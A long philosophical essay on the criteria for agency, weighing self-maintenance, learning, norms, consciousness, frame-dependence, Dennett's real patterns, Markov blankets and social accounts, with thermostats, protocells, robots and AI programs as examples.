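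The five programs do exchange information, so we can treat them as we treated the kettle company. We can stop one of the repairers and see whether the planner gives its part to another. We can also change the planner's description of the job and see whether the others change what they do. If both happen, the group has a goal that doesn't depend on any particular repairer, and is a good candidate for a group agent. If each program just works from its own copy of the same request, the five are more like villagers cooperating on a shared need.

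Chai and Railton observe that an organised group can be an agent and also consist of agents. A repairer is an agent in its own right if it can still find and correct errors in its own part when we cut its messages. If it can only carry out the planner's next command, it is closer to a tool.

To judge whether a person and a program form one agent, it is more informative to trace how a change of goal spreads between them than to check whether they share a goal. The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues merge a robot and the person it helps into one agent when they have the same goal, and would presumably do the same with the treasurer and her program. But if she decides to close the accounts instead, the program will go on repairing them until somebody tells it about the change.

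Miehling and colleagues suggest that two programs together have a kind of autonomy that neither has alone, because one can set the other's goal. But a single program that writes itself a to-do list also sets sub-goals, and in both cases the sub-goals serve a task that came from a person. They also make a more worrying point, that the original task constrains the sub-goals less as the chain grows longer. If each hand-over has an independent 95% chance of preserving what the treasurer meant, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten of them preserve it. The program that runs the tests can catch some of these errors, but only if it has her original request to compare the results with.

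## Must an agent be alive or conscious?

If the treasurer's program fails, the accounts stay wrong, but the program is unharmed and, as far as anyone can tell, feels no disappointment. Some philosophers and biologists accept that feedback and goal states produce goal pursuit, but deny that such a program is an agent. Some of them hold that an agent must keep itself going and act by its own norms. Others hold that it must understand what it is doing, or at least feel something.

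### A cell that keeps itself going

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, complained that most definitions of an agent rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They start from a description that hardly anyone would dispute, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they draw three conditions:

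- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: at least sometimes, the system itself changes how it and its surroundings affect each other.
- Normativity: the system regulates this exchange by a norm that it generates itself, and it can fail to meet that norm. (A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.)

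The model is a protocell, a minimal cell that researchers study in simulations and in test tubes. The reactions inside it supply one another with the molecules they need, and together they build and repair a membrane. The membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, and it would decay without the reactions. The cell's boundary therefore exists independently of any observer.

Suppose that salt leaks through the membrane and that the cell can pump it out. The numbers here are invented. Let I be the concentration of salt inside, O the concentration outside, and P the rate of pumping, so that

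change in I per hour = 0.1 (O − I) − P.

If O rises from 100 to 150 and the cell does nothing, I climbs towards 150 and the cell bursts when I reaches 120. If the cell instead starts to pump at 4 units an hour once I passes 105, I settles at 150 − 40 = 110 and the cell survives.

Apart from the sign of the last term, this is the equation for the heated room, and the pump works like a thermostat. But a thermostat goes on opening and closing its switch even when control fails and the room freezes. The cell's pump runs on energy from reactions that need an intact membrane, and if the pump fails, the membrane doesn't stay intact and the pump is soon lost too. The limit of 120 follows from how the cell works, so nobody had to choose it.

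The second condition is harder to make exact. One might say that the active party is whichever supplies the energy, and for that reason Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that gliding is something the bird does, since small movements of its wings determine where the wind takes it. Their own proposal uses three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
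dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is all the conditions that shape their effects on each other. The first two equations are symmetric between the system and its surroundings. The third adds that the system changes some of those conditions during some period T. A diver and a man who slips off the same cliff fall in the same way, but the diver's muscles brought about the change from standing to falling. In the protocell, p would include whether the pump is on.

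Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Marks itself off | Changes the exchange | Own norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

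Only the bacterium acts. The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor isn't one of their actions.

### Why the norms have to be the system's own

The argument against thermostats and robots runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a distinct system that acts by itself according to norms.
2. If an observer or designer supplies the boundary or the norm, we have explained one agent only by assuming another.
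3. To avoid a regress, an agent must therefore supply its own boundary and norms.
4. A system can do this if it is a network of processes that keep one another going, and if it regulates its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain the network.
5. Thermostats and ordinary robots are not such networks, so they are not agents.

This argument doesn't support judging agency by human form. Barandiaran and colleagues say that all three conditions depend on the system's inner organisation, so a bacterium can be an agent without resembling a human. On their account, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity, habits or social customs. They disagree with List and Pettit about which kind of organisation makes a system an agent.

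Premise 2 seems too strong. A robot's designer chose which parts to connect, but the connections now exist whether or not anyone is thinking about the robot, and we can find them by cutting wires and seeing what stops. The regress of norms also ends. The robot got its goal from an engineer, who got some of her goals from her upbringing and some from natural selection, which isn't an agent in the ordinary sense. Saying that one agent's goal came from another is no more circular than saying that a child's surname came from her mother.

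Premise 4 can stand without premise 2, as a proposal about which systems have something at stake. Under this proposal, the thermostat clearly has nothing at stake. Its bimetal strip would remain a bimetal strip on a shelf, so the strip's existence doesn't depend on the switch or the boiler. The result is the same if the thermostat hangs in a greenhouse where frost would crack it. It protects itself by keeping the greenhouse warm, but its parts don't produce or sustain one another.

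The bottle-righting robot also fails to meet the definition, as long as somebody else charges its battery. If it instead drives to a charger whenever the battery is low, it seems to come close to meeting it. Scanning and driving depend on the charge, and the charge depends on scanning and driving, so each process would run down without the others. Because Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for a particular exchange with the environment, the robot might be an agent when it looks for its charger but not when it rights bottles. If its owner switches on the charger only after the robot has righted ten bottles, righting bottles also helps to keep it going, even though its movements at the table have not changed.

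They also require the regulation to involve the system as a whole, which gives them a reply. They count a part that follows a fixed norm, such as "recharge at 20%", as an external constraint. But many animals have reflexes that work independently of the rest of the body, and the status of such reflexes is one of the problems they list as unsolved. They also concede that whoever builds the model often decides whether something is a changed condition or just another variable. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports Simon McGregor's objection that the three conditions are hard to express mathematically.

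The kettle company fits Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency much better than the robot does. Sales pay for wages, wages keep the factory staffed, and the factory makes the kettles that the company sells. Any one department would soon close without the others. The company can change its prices or its suppliers, and if it chooses badly for long enough, it goes bankrupt. Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work, but their definition seems to fit a company more easily than it fits most machines.

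Some agents don't maintain themselves, but pursue goals in ways that end their own existence. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies as a result, and a charity may plan to spend all its money on vaccinations and then close. It would be strange to deny that the bee itself acted, even if a larger system, such as the hive, benefits from the sting.

### Goals from design, learning and selection

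A more common objection, as with the torpedo, is that a machine's goal belongs to its makers. For this reason Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, grants a programmed robot only "pseudo-agency". But a bacterium's attraction to sugar was also imposed on it, by natural selection. If an imposed goal disqualifies the robot, we need to explain why it doesn't disqualify the bacterium.

In work from 1985 to 1999, the philosopher Fred Dretske tied agency to learning rather than life. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains his view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. When the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird afterwards pecks because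 of what the state indicates, and that its behaviour is an action governed by thought.

A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, must have a state that correlates with the season, because its flowers change colour at the height of summer. On Dretske's view, neither acts, because neither learned to respond this way. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why design or evolution could not establish the same connection as learning. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to reply merely that plants and thermostats would then be agents, but accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

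Butlin argues against Dretske that learning isn't enough for agency. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pandas and cause it to answer "panda", and training preserved them because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it seems no more an agent than a heart, which also has a function. Butlin proposes that an agent must also be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what that output makes possible later.

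Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour. Suppose that a program can collect 2 points at once, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but lets it collect 10 points on the next move. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s, and moves it towards

R + γ Q(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next action, and γ discounts the future. Once the program has learned that collecting the points behind the door is worth 10, its estimate for opening the door moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if γ is 0.9. Since 9 is more than 2, it starts to open the door for the sake of what comes next. AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answers don't affect which picture it sees next.

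This account helps explain how a machine can acquire a goal that nobody wrote into its program. But suppose one bottle-righting robot learned its program through rewards, and an engineer copied the finished program into a second robot. Both robots will do the same thing when we move the bottle or change the number that specifies "upright". Whether the robots have the goal now doesn't depend on their histories, which only explain why they have it.

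Barandiaran and colleagues would not count either robot as an agent, because they exclude systems that only optimise a function set from outside. Their better reason is that the robots lose nothing by failing. Having a stake in a goal is different from being its source. An employee, for example, may lose her job if she ignores the firm's goal, even though she didn't choose it.

### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

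Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, also asks for norms, but norms in a more demanding sense. A rule forbids a particular output, whereas a norm, such as not asserting things without enough evidence, applies even in situations that no rule foresaw. Sarma holds that responding to norms is what separates agents from instruments, and that language models trained on human ratings can't do it. The argument has five main steps:

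1. Every physical system has limited bandwidth, energy and computing capacity, so its ordinary processing will sometimes fail.
2. A system that norms govern therefore needs an alarm. The alarm can't work by inference, because it would then depend on the capacity that may be failing and would need a further monitor, and so on without end.
3. Such a system must treat some boundaries as not for sale at any price, and it must be able to stop when one of them is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value.
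4. In an optimising system, the maximising of a single number determines every change of state and every output.
5. Such a system will trade any boundary for a large enough gain and never really stops, so norms cannot govern it.

For a language model, the single number in step 4 comes from a second model that developers train to predict people's ratings. Sarma's example of step 5 is a system that will give up accuracy, which contributes 100 to its score, if doing so adds 101 in user satisfaction.

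A functionalist, who holds that mental states depend on the job they do, might object that a model that behaves just like an agent should count as one. Sarma replies that a recording and a witness can both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. This reply is less effective against someone who looks at organisation rather than a single sentence, because the recording would play the same sentence whatever the lawyers asked. Sarma adds that the model's imitation of an agent breaks down in new situations, under pressure from hostile users and when aims conflict. People also give in under pressure, but Sarma calls the human failure a violation of a norm and the machine's a mathematical necessity. That distinction depends entirely on step 4.

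Step 4 is the weakest. Training pushes a model towards higher scores, but the finished model normally writes by calculating next-token probabilities from fixed parameters, without calculating a score. Sarma makes the same distinction in defence of human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet it produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", creatures whose mechanisms work by their own rules. By the same reasoning, a trained network runs whatever mechanisms training produced, which could include one that blocks an output absolutely. For example, if a network multiplies one signal by another that is zero, the result is zero however large the first signal is. The success of hostile prompts suggests that many refusals in existing models are less absolute than this, but finding out whether a particular model contains such a boundary requires examining that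 model, because the mathematics of training doesn't settle it.

The alarm in step 2 also raises a difficulty. A fuse in a boiler may melt at 90 °C and cut the power. The fuse responds to a boundary, but it doesn't infer anything, and it stops the process instead of adjusting it. Nobody would say that norms govern the boiler. Sarma discusses a similar device, a timer that restarts a computer when its software hangs, and says that an agent's alarm must be integrated into the agent and not external to what it monitors. But then the argument needs an account of integration, which the regress alone doesn't provide.

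Sarma leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could have a genuine alarm. This is a large concession, because the treasurer's program is such a system. The software around the model could refuse to delete any file, whatever the model wrote. Sarma would call this management from outside, but the software is outside only the model and is still part of the running program. Finally, a spider does not hold itself to standards of evidence. If an agent must respond to norms in this sense, spiders are instruments, and the requirement seems more suitable for persons.

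### The room and the nation

The second objection concerns the mind. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know. He follows English instructions that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call some of the symbols a story, others questions, and the ones he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

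The most natural reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Defenders of the reply can say that he now contains two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle sees no reason to believe this apart from the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers show understanding.

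Ned Block's example in *The China Brain* concerns experience. He imagines that the government of China persuades a billion people to imitate a human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and follows one small instruction for what to do next, given the current state and input. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and radio connects the system to an artificial body. The system could be functionally equivalent to a particular human being. Still, Block sees "prima facie doubt" about whether it has qualitative states, such as the way pain feels (quoted in Pautz and Stoljar, *Introduction*).

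According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ people. Our intuitions about what such a crowd could feel are probably unreliable. But as with the enormous lookup table, the size of the example doesn't affect what is possible in principle.

If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, running a program is not enough for understanding, and if Block's Chinese nation argument is right, having the functional organisation of a human being is not enough for experience. Neither conclusion rules out agency by itself. We would also have to assume, in Searle's case, that nothing can act without understanding what it does and, in Block's, that nothing can act without feeling anything.

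Giving both systems a task shows how much these premises add. Suppose the symbols entering Searle's room come from a camera over the robot's table, and the symbols he hands out move the gripper. Searle considers a similar case, in which the room controls a robot, and answers that he still wouldn't understand anything. That seems right about him. But when somebody slides the bottle to the right, the symbols change, he follows the instructions, and the gripper moves to the bottle's new position. Block's nation could do the same with its artificial body. That body isn't like Peacocke's puppet, because no citizen has a plan for it, and most of them needn't know that there is a bottle. If anything here is trying to stand the bottle up, it must be the whole system.

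### Does anything matter to a thermostat?

One can argue that an agent must be alive or conscious because a goal has to matter to whoever has it, and nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. Getting water matters to a thirsty dog, but reaching 20 degrees doesn't matter to a heating controller. If we reversed the controller's rule, it would drive the room away from 20 degrees instead, and neither result would be better for it. We would then be speaking of the controller's goal only by analogy with our own. Searle says the same about thermostats and automatic doors. We describe our tools as if they knew things because they are extensions of our purposes, and in his view "no philosophical ice is cut by such examples".

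The self-maintenance account casts doubt on the second step of this argument. Too much salt is bad for the protocell, in the sense that the protocell will burst, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. So perhaps things can matter to a system without experience. A defender of the argument will answer that salt is bad for the protocell only as rust is bad for a car. Unlike a car, the protocell does something about the threat and exists only because it does, but I doubt this would convince anyone who thinks that caring is a feeling.

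Minimal agency, the kind that separates a spider from a stone, doesn't include consciousness. Ball describes a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell chases a bacterium among red blood cells, follows its zigzags and engulfs it. He reports that biologists now rarely consider conscious intention necessary for agency. If consciousness were necessary, we couldn't say whether a starfish was an agent until we knew whether it was conscious. Yet people who disagree about whether a starfish is conscious mostly agree about what it will do when it finds a mussel.

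Human cases support the same conclusion. A sleepwalker may step round a chair, open the fridge and eat what is inside. We wouldn't blame him for eating someone else's food, and we might hesitate to say that he acted, but he still guided his movements round the chair and to the fridge. Our hesitation seems to be about whether he can answer for what he did, which is a question about persons.

### The word and the behaviour

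Someone who thinks agency requires experience can always say that the immune cell and the sleepwalker are agents only in a loose sense. It helps to describe a case without using the word "agent". Suppose everyone agrees that the nation's artificial body will reach for the bottle wherever we put it, that no single citizen intends this, and that nobody knows whether the nation feels anything. If two people still disagree about whether the nation is an agent, they are probably disagreeing about what to call it.

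Much of the dispute over whether an agent must be alive or conscious comes from using the word "agency" in different senses. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and a level at which the agent itself, not just events in its parts, determines what it does. They note that researchers may disagree about which level counts as "agency", and that philosophers who write about morality and free will typically mean the fourth. A biologist who studies bacteria and a philosopher who studies promises can give different answers and both be right, if they say which level they mean.

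Searle's room and Block's nation are designed to behave just as a system with a mind would, so we should expect the same answers and movements from them whether or not they understand or experience anything. Somebody might discover that certain abilities do require experience, but that would be a finding about how minds work, and Searle and Block assume the opposite in their examples. Whether the nation can suffer is still a real question, and the answer would affect how we ought to treat it, but it wouldn't help us predict what the nation will do.

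The disputes about norms and self-maintenance are partly about behaviour. If Sarma is right about a particular model, each of its refusals gives way under enough pressure, and researchers can test this by increasing the pressure. A refusal that gives way was not absolute, though one that holds throughout the tests might still give way under more pressure.

A system that depends on its own activity should also behave differently from one that doesn't. The self-charging robot will leave a bottle on its side when its battery is low. This behaviour isn't conclusive, because a robot whose only goal is to keep bottles upright also needs to protect itself, since it can't right them with a flat battery. One way to tell the two apart is to add a second robot that does the job just as well, and make sure that the first can detect this. If the first robot was protecting itself only so that bottles would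 be kept upright, it no longer needs to.

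## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

Suppose the self-charging robot keeps protecting itself after the second robot has taken over its work. We might conclude that survival is one of its goals. But someone could reply that its goal is to keep bottles upright by righting them itself. With a little ingenuity, we can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour, including that of things nobody would call agents.

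Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, or as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. We can also describe a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 °C, as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C. If something is an agent whenever some goal fits what it does, then everything is an agent, and calling something an agent tells us nothing about it.

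### Goals that fit any behaviour

Abel and colleagues recall that researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its choices have known since about 1998 that any choices are consistent with every outcome being worth zero to the system. In that case, no choice is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, the cheese is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, and the mouse finds it in ten trials out of ten. At least four goals are consistent with this behaviour.

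| What the mouse supposedly wants | Probability of its ten turns | Prediction for the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | Towards the cheese |
| Nothing | 1/1,024 | Either way |
| To make exactly those ten turns | 1 | None |
| To avoid cheese, though it always picks the worst way of doing so | 1 | Towards the cheese |

The goal of wanting nothing fits the mouse's turns, but someone who assumes it can only guess what the next turn will be. The mouse would get all ten turns right by luck about once in a thousand tries. If we require a goal to improve our predictions, we can rule this one out.

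Simplicity rules out the desire to make exactly those ten turns, though prediction alone doesn't. The description of that desire needs another entry for every turn the mouse makes, while "it wants cheese" stays the same length. What counts as simple depends partly on the language we use, so this reply is weak for a handful of observations. It becomes stronger as the list of turns grows, because no sensible language has a short word for every long list.

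Intervention can help distinguish two goals that have so far led to the same choices. If the mouse might be after the smell and not the cheese, we can put a scented cloth on one side and odourless cheese on the other. No such experiment rules out the incompetent cheese-hater, because it will turn the same way as a cheese-lover however we arrange the cheese. This matters less if a goal is whatever a system steers towards, because both descriptions then give the mouse the same goal and differ only over how it feels about reaching the cheese.

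The same tests give us no reason to attribute a goal to the rock. If we dig a hollow halfway down the hill, the rock will roll in and stay there, although the valley is lower. We could say instead that it wants to go down whatever slope it is on, but this predicts nothing beyond "it rolls downhill". The rock that supposedly wants to convince people it is a rock behaves the same when nobody is there. The broken thermostat gives the same output whether we open a window or light a fire, so "it is stuck at 20" predicts everything that its supposed goal does.

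These replies defeat the objection that everything is equally an agent, but they all rely on our choices about what to compare a prediction with, which language to measure simplicity in, and which interventions to try.

### Four prior choices

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices. Largely following Barandiaran and colleagues, they define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on one of the choices in the reference frame.

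They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. If she is feeling her way across a dark room, it is natural to count the stick as part of her, because she acts and perceives at its tip. If she is turning it over to look for cracks, it belongs to her surroundings. Suppose the stick snaps halfway across the room and she gets to the door anyway. The system has coped with internal damage if the stick is inside the boundary, and with a change of circumstances if it is outside. Which of Pettit's two kinds of robustness the system shows therefore depends on where we draw the boundary. The same goes for a learning program that uses a neural network to process what it observes. We can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, and the best policy may depend on which we choose.

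The source of an action depends on which variables our model includes. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's fall originates outside the ball, whereas a bird's wingbeats seem to originate in the bird. But if our model of the demolition begins with the ball already moving, the ball looks like the source until we add the crane driver's lever. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test for agents also depends on the choice of variables.

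We also need a criterion for when a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues compare predictions based on the goal with random guessing, and a working thermostat scores well. Orseau and colleagues compare them with the predictions of a simple rule, which makes the thermostat a borderline case. Whether the thermostat meaningfully has a goal therefore depends on which comparison we think matters.

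Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is adaptive if changing its output is enough, but not if it has to change the rule it follows. We ran into this problem with the adaptive memristor.

The four claims aren't equally strong. Abel and colleagues say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, but they say only that the source of action depends on the choice of variables in some cases. Such cases don't show that every verdict depends on the frame. A verdict can also stay the same when the conditions behind it depend on choices. An agent must meet all the conditions, so anything that fails at least one under every reasonable choice is not an agent in any reasonable frame. A dog probably meets them all in any frame that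 anyone would seriously propose. Frame-dependence therefore matters most for borderline cases like the thermostat, provided we can say what makes a frame reasonable.

### Relative like velocity?

Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a property can be both relative and objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is objectively 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. In both frames, she is moving 5 km/h faster than a seated passenger.

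Similarly, one observer may count the thermostat alone as the system, and another may include the boiler. They may disagree about whether the system is an agent, but they should agree that the room will warm up again after somebody shuts the window, and that it won't if somebody cuts the wire. Kagan and colleagues' classes also apply only once someone has decided which system to classify, and they admit that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another.

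The comparison with velocity isn't perfect. Physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. Some frames for agency are also bad, whereas the train is as good a frame for velocity as the ground, and this difference favours the view that agency is objective. If we draw a boundary round the robot's left wheel and one leg of the table, no goal will help us predict what that combination does. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing one are defensible and suggest predictive or explanatory power, and the choice isn't arbitrary if one frame predicts better than another.

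How a system works can also make some choices of variables better than others. Horibe and Suzuki distinguish the variables that a system's own workings respond to from those that an observer uses to describe it. For instance, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of losing oxygen. It can evolve to weaken this link if warmth no longer signals low oxygen. An observer can leave temperature out of the model, but will then fail to predict when the genes switch off.

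Scientists do use different frames in practice. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how four fields would treat a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model each tube of the mould with the equation

dρᵢ/dt = α (ρ*ᵢ − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in tube i, ρ*ᵢ is its target, and the sum runs over the neighbouring tubes. The first term works like our heating controller and the second spreads material between neighbours. This is enough for a control theorist to call the mould a minimal agent. A developmental biologist would also see it as pursuing a goal. A cognitive scientist would probably say it isn't an agent because it lacks memory and representations of its goals, and a computer scientist would see a search algorithm running without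 an agent.

Hallgren concludes that the fields' descriptions of the mould are different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each suited to a purpose, and not discoveries of an inherent property. But he also says that the fields make different predictions. The cognitive scientist, for example, expects the mould not to learn better strategies from experience. We could test this by running the same mould through a series of mazes, and the result would be a fact about the mould, whichever framework had suggested the experiment.

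### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett tries to find a middle position between the view that beliefs and goals are things in the head and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in which stripes of ten black dots alternate with stripes of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while describing it as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If random errors spoil the picture, one can still send the description of the stripes along with corrections. With an efficient code, the corrections take about 422 bits when a tenth of the dots are wrong and about 730 when a quarter are wrong. When half are wrong, the corrections take 900 bits, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

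Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Observers therefore choose which pattern to use, but they don't create it. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern that predicts the next dot 75% of the time, and Brown uses a complicated one that is right 95% of the time. At even odds, Jones gains an average of 50p for each pound he bets, and Brown gains 90p. If Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place twice as many bets, Jones makes more money. Neither is under an illusion. Dennett contrasts them with astrologers, who get rich by selling their patterns to other people, never by betting on them.

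He extends this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. A pattern of five cells called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. No cell moves, yet anyone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 100 squares further along after 400 ticks, unless it runs into something. One could even use gliders and similar parts to build a computer that plays chess. It would occupy trillions of cells, and by far the easiest way to predict what they will do would be to work out a good chess move.

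Compression alone doesn't quite answer the objection about the rock. "It wants to go down" is a much shorter description of the rock's descent than a list of its positions, so the rock's desire would pass Dennett's test. We also need to compare that description with other short ones. A law of motion predicts more about the rock without mentioning desire, whereas no description of similar length predicts the chess computer's moves as well as the assumption that it wants to win.

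Dennett's position also shows a limit to the comparison with velocity. He imagines that Brown and Jones have each worked out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Both sets predict her behaviour well over many years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each man treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set is really hers. Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects this comparison because no one bets differently when a temperature is given as 32 °F instead of 0 °C, whereas Brown and Jones do bet differently about Ella.

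This may well be right about a person's tangled beliefs, but it is less convincing about the bottle-righting robot. If two interpretations gave the robot different goals, we could usually find out which was better by changing the number that specifies "upright".

### Drawing the boundary with statistics

Some researchers hope that mathematics can at least settle where a system ends. They use the idea of a Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off whatever is inside it from everything else. Once we know the state of the blanket B, the outside E tells us nothing more about the inside I:

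P(I | B, E) = P(I | B).

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain Markov blankets with the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and a neighbour who hears it may ring the owner. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge).

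The surge belongs in the blanket because, once the alarm has sounded, learning of a surge changes the probability of movement, even though surges have nothing to do with movement. Suppose that movement and surges each occur on 10% of nights, independently, and that either always sets off the alarm. The alarm then sounds on 19% of nights, and there is movement on about 53% of those. If the owner learns that there was also a surge, the probability of movement drops back to 10%, because the surge alone would have set off the alarm. A call from the neighbour then makes no difference, since it could only tell her about the alarm.

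The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues apply Markov blankets to physical boundaries as part of their free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which any self-organising system must minimise a quantity called free energy to cope with its environment. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside cannot influence, and active states, which the outside cannot influence. *Answering Schrödinger's question* lists as examples the surface of a cell, the surfaces of our sense organs, and "carefully chosen" nodes of the World Wide Web. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a Markov blanket and that smaller blankets can combine into larger ones, from single cells up to a human being. *Multiscale integration* calls such claims ontological, meaning they concern what the boundaries really are, and says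 that biological systems "carve out their own boundaries".

Bruineberg and colleagues accuse this literature of confusing "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model and help people make inferences with it, with "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. The mathematics works well for Pearl blankets, but this doesn't justify Friston blankets, which need additional philosophical premises. The alarm example shows why, because the blanket of "movement" includes a cat and a power surge, which hardly form a boundary around anything. The blanket also changes if we describe the house in more detail. If we add the motion sensor that connects movement to the alarm, the sensor joins the blanket, and the alarm and the surge drop out, although nothing in the house has changed.

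Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the confusion is dangerous but would replace the sharp distinction with a continuum. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of Markov blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

Markov blankets don't seem to settle the case of Bohr's stick either. Once we know the pressure on the woman's palm and the movements of her hand, we can learn nothing more from the floor about what is going on inside her. The forces and movements at the tip of the stick screen off the combined system of woman and stick in much the same way. Both boundaries are real, so we still have to choose between them. *Multiscale integration* accepts this, since it allows scientists to favour different boundaries depending on what they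 want to explain.

Even if everyone agreed on a system's boundary, we still wouldn't know whether there was an agent inside it. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* applies the free energy principle to anything that physically exists, and says that every such thing looks as if it were inferring the properties of its surroundings. That includes the rock, so the original objection applies again.

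### Agency as something people grant

These accounts all assume that agency is a property of the system, even if it is relative to a frame. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that it is instead a status people give to one another, and sometimes to other things, in social interaction. In their view, it makes no sense to look for agency inside an AI model or to say that newer models have more of it. They accept that agents have some control over what they do, but hold that agency also depends on other people, who praise or blame an agent and recognise its rights and duties.

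Timaite and Castelle draw partly on evidence from anthropology. Some languages, including Samoan, can mark the subject of "the boy threw the rock" differently from the subject of "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists clues about whom the speakers regard as an agent. They cite an experiment in which some people came to see a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle also examine six definitions of an agent that AI researchers published between 1993 and 1997. All six mention some form of control, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability, namely obligation.

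This evidence supports the claim that people differ in how they attribute agency, and that AI researchers have mostly ignored accountability, but it doesn't show that the researchers' concept of agency is incoherent. Timaite and Castelle picked the six definitions as typical examples and scored them against a framework that already treats accountability as part of agency. A definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals will naturally score low, because it isn't meant to cover accountability. Timaite and Castelle's concept of agency is closer to personhood.

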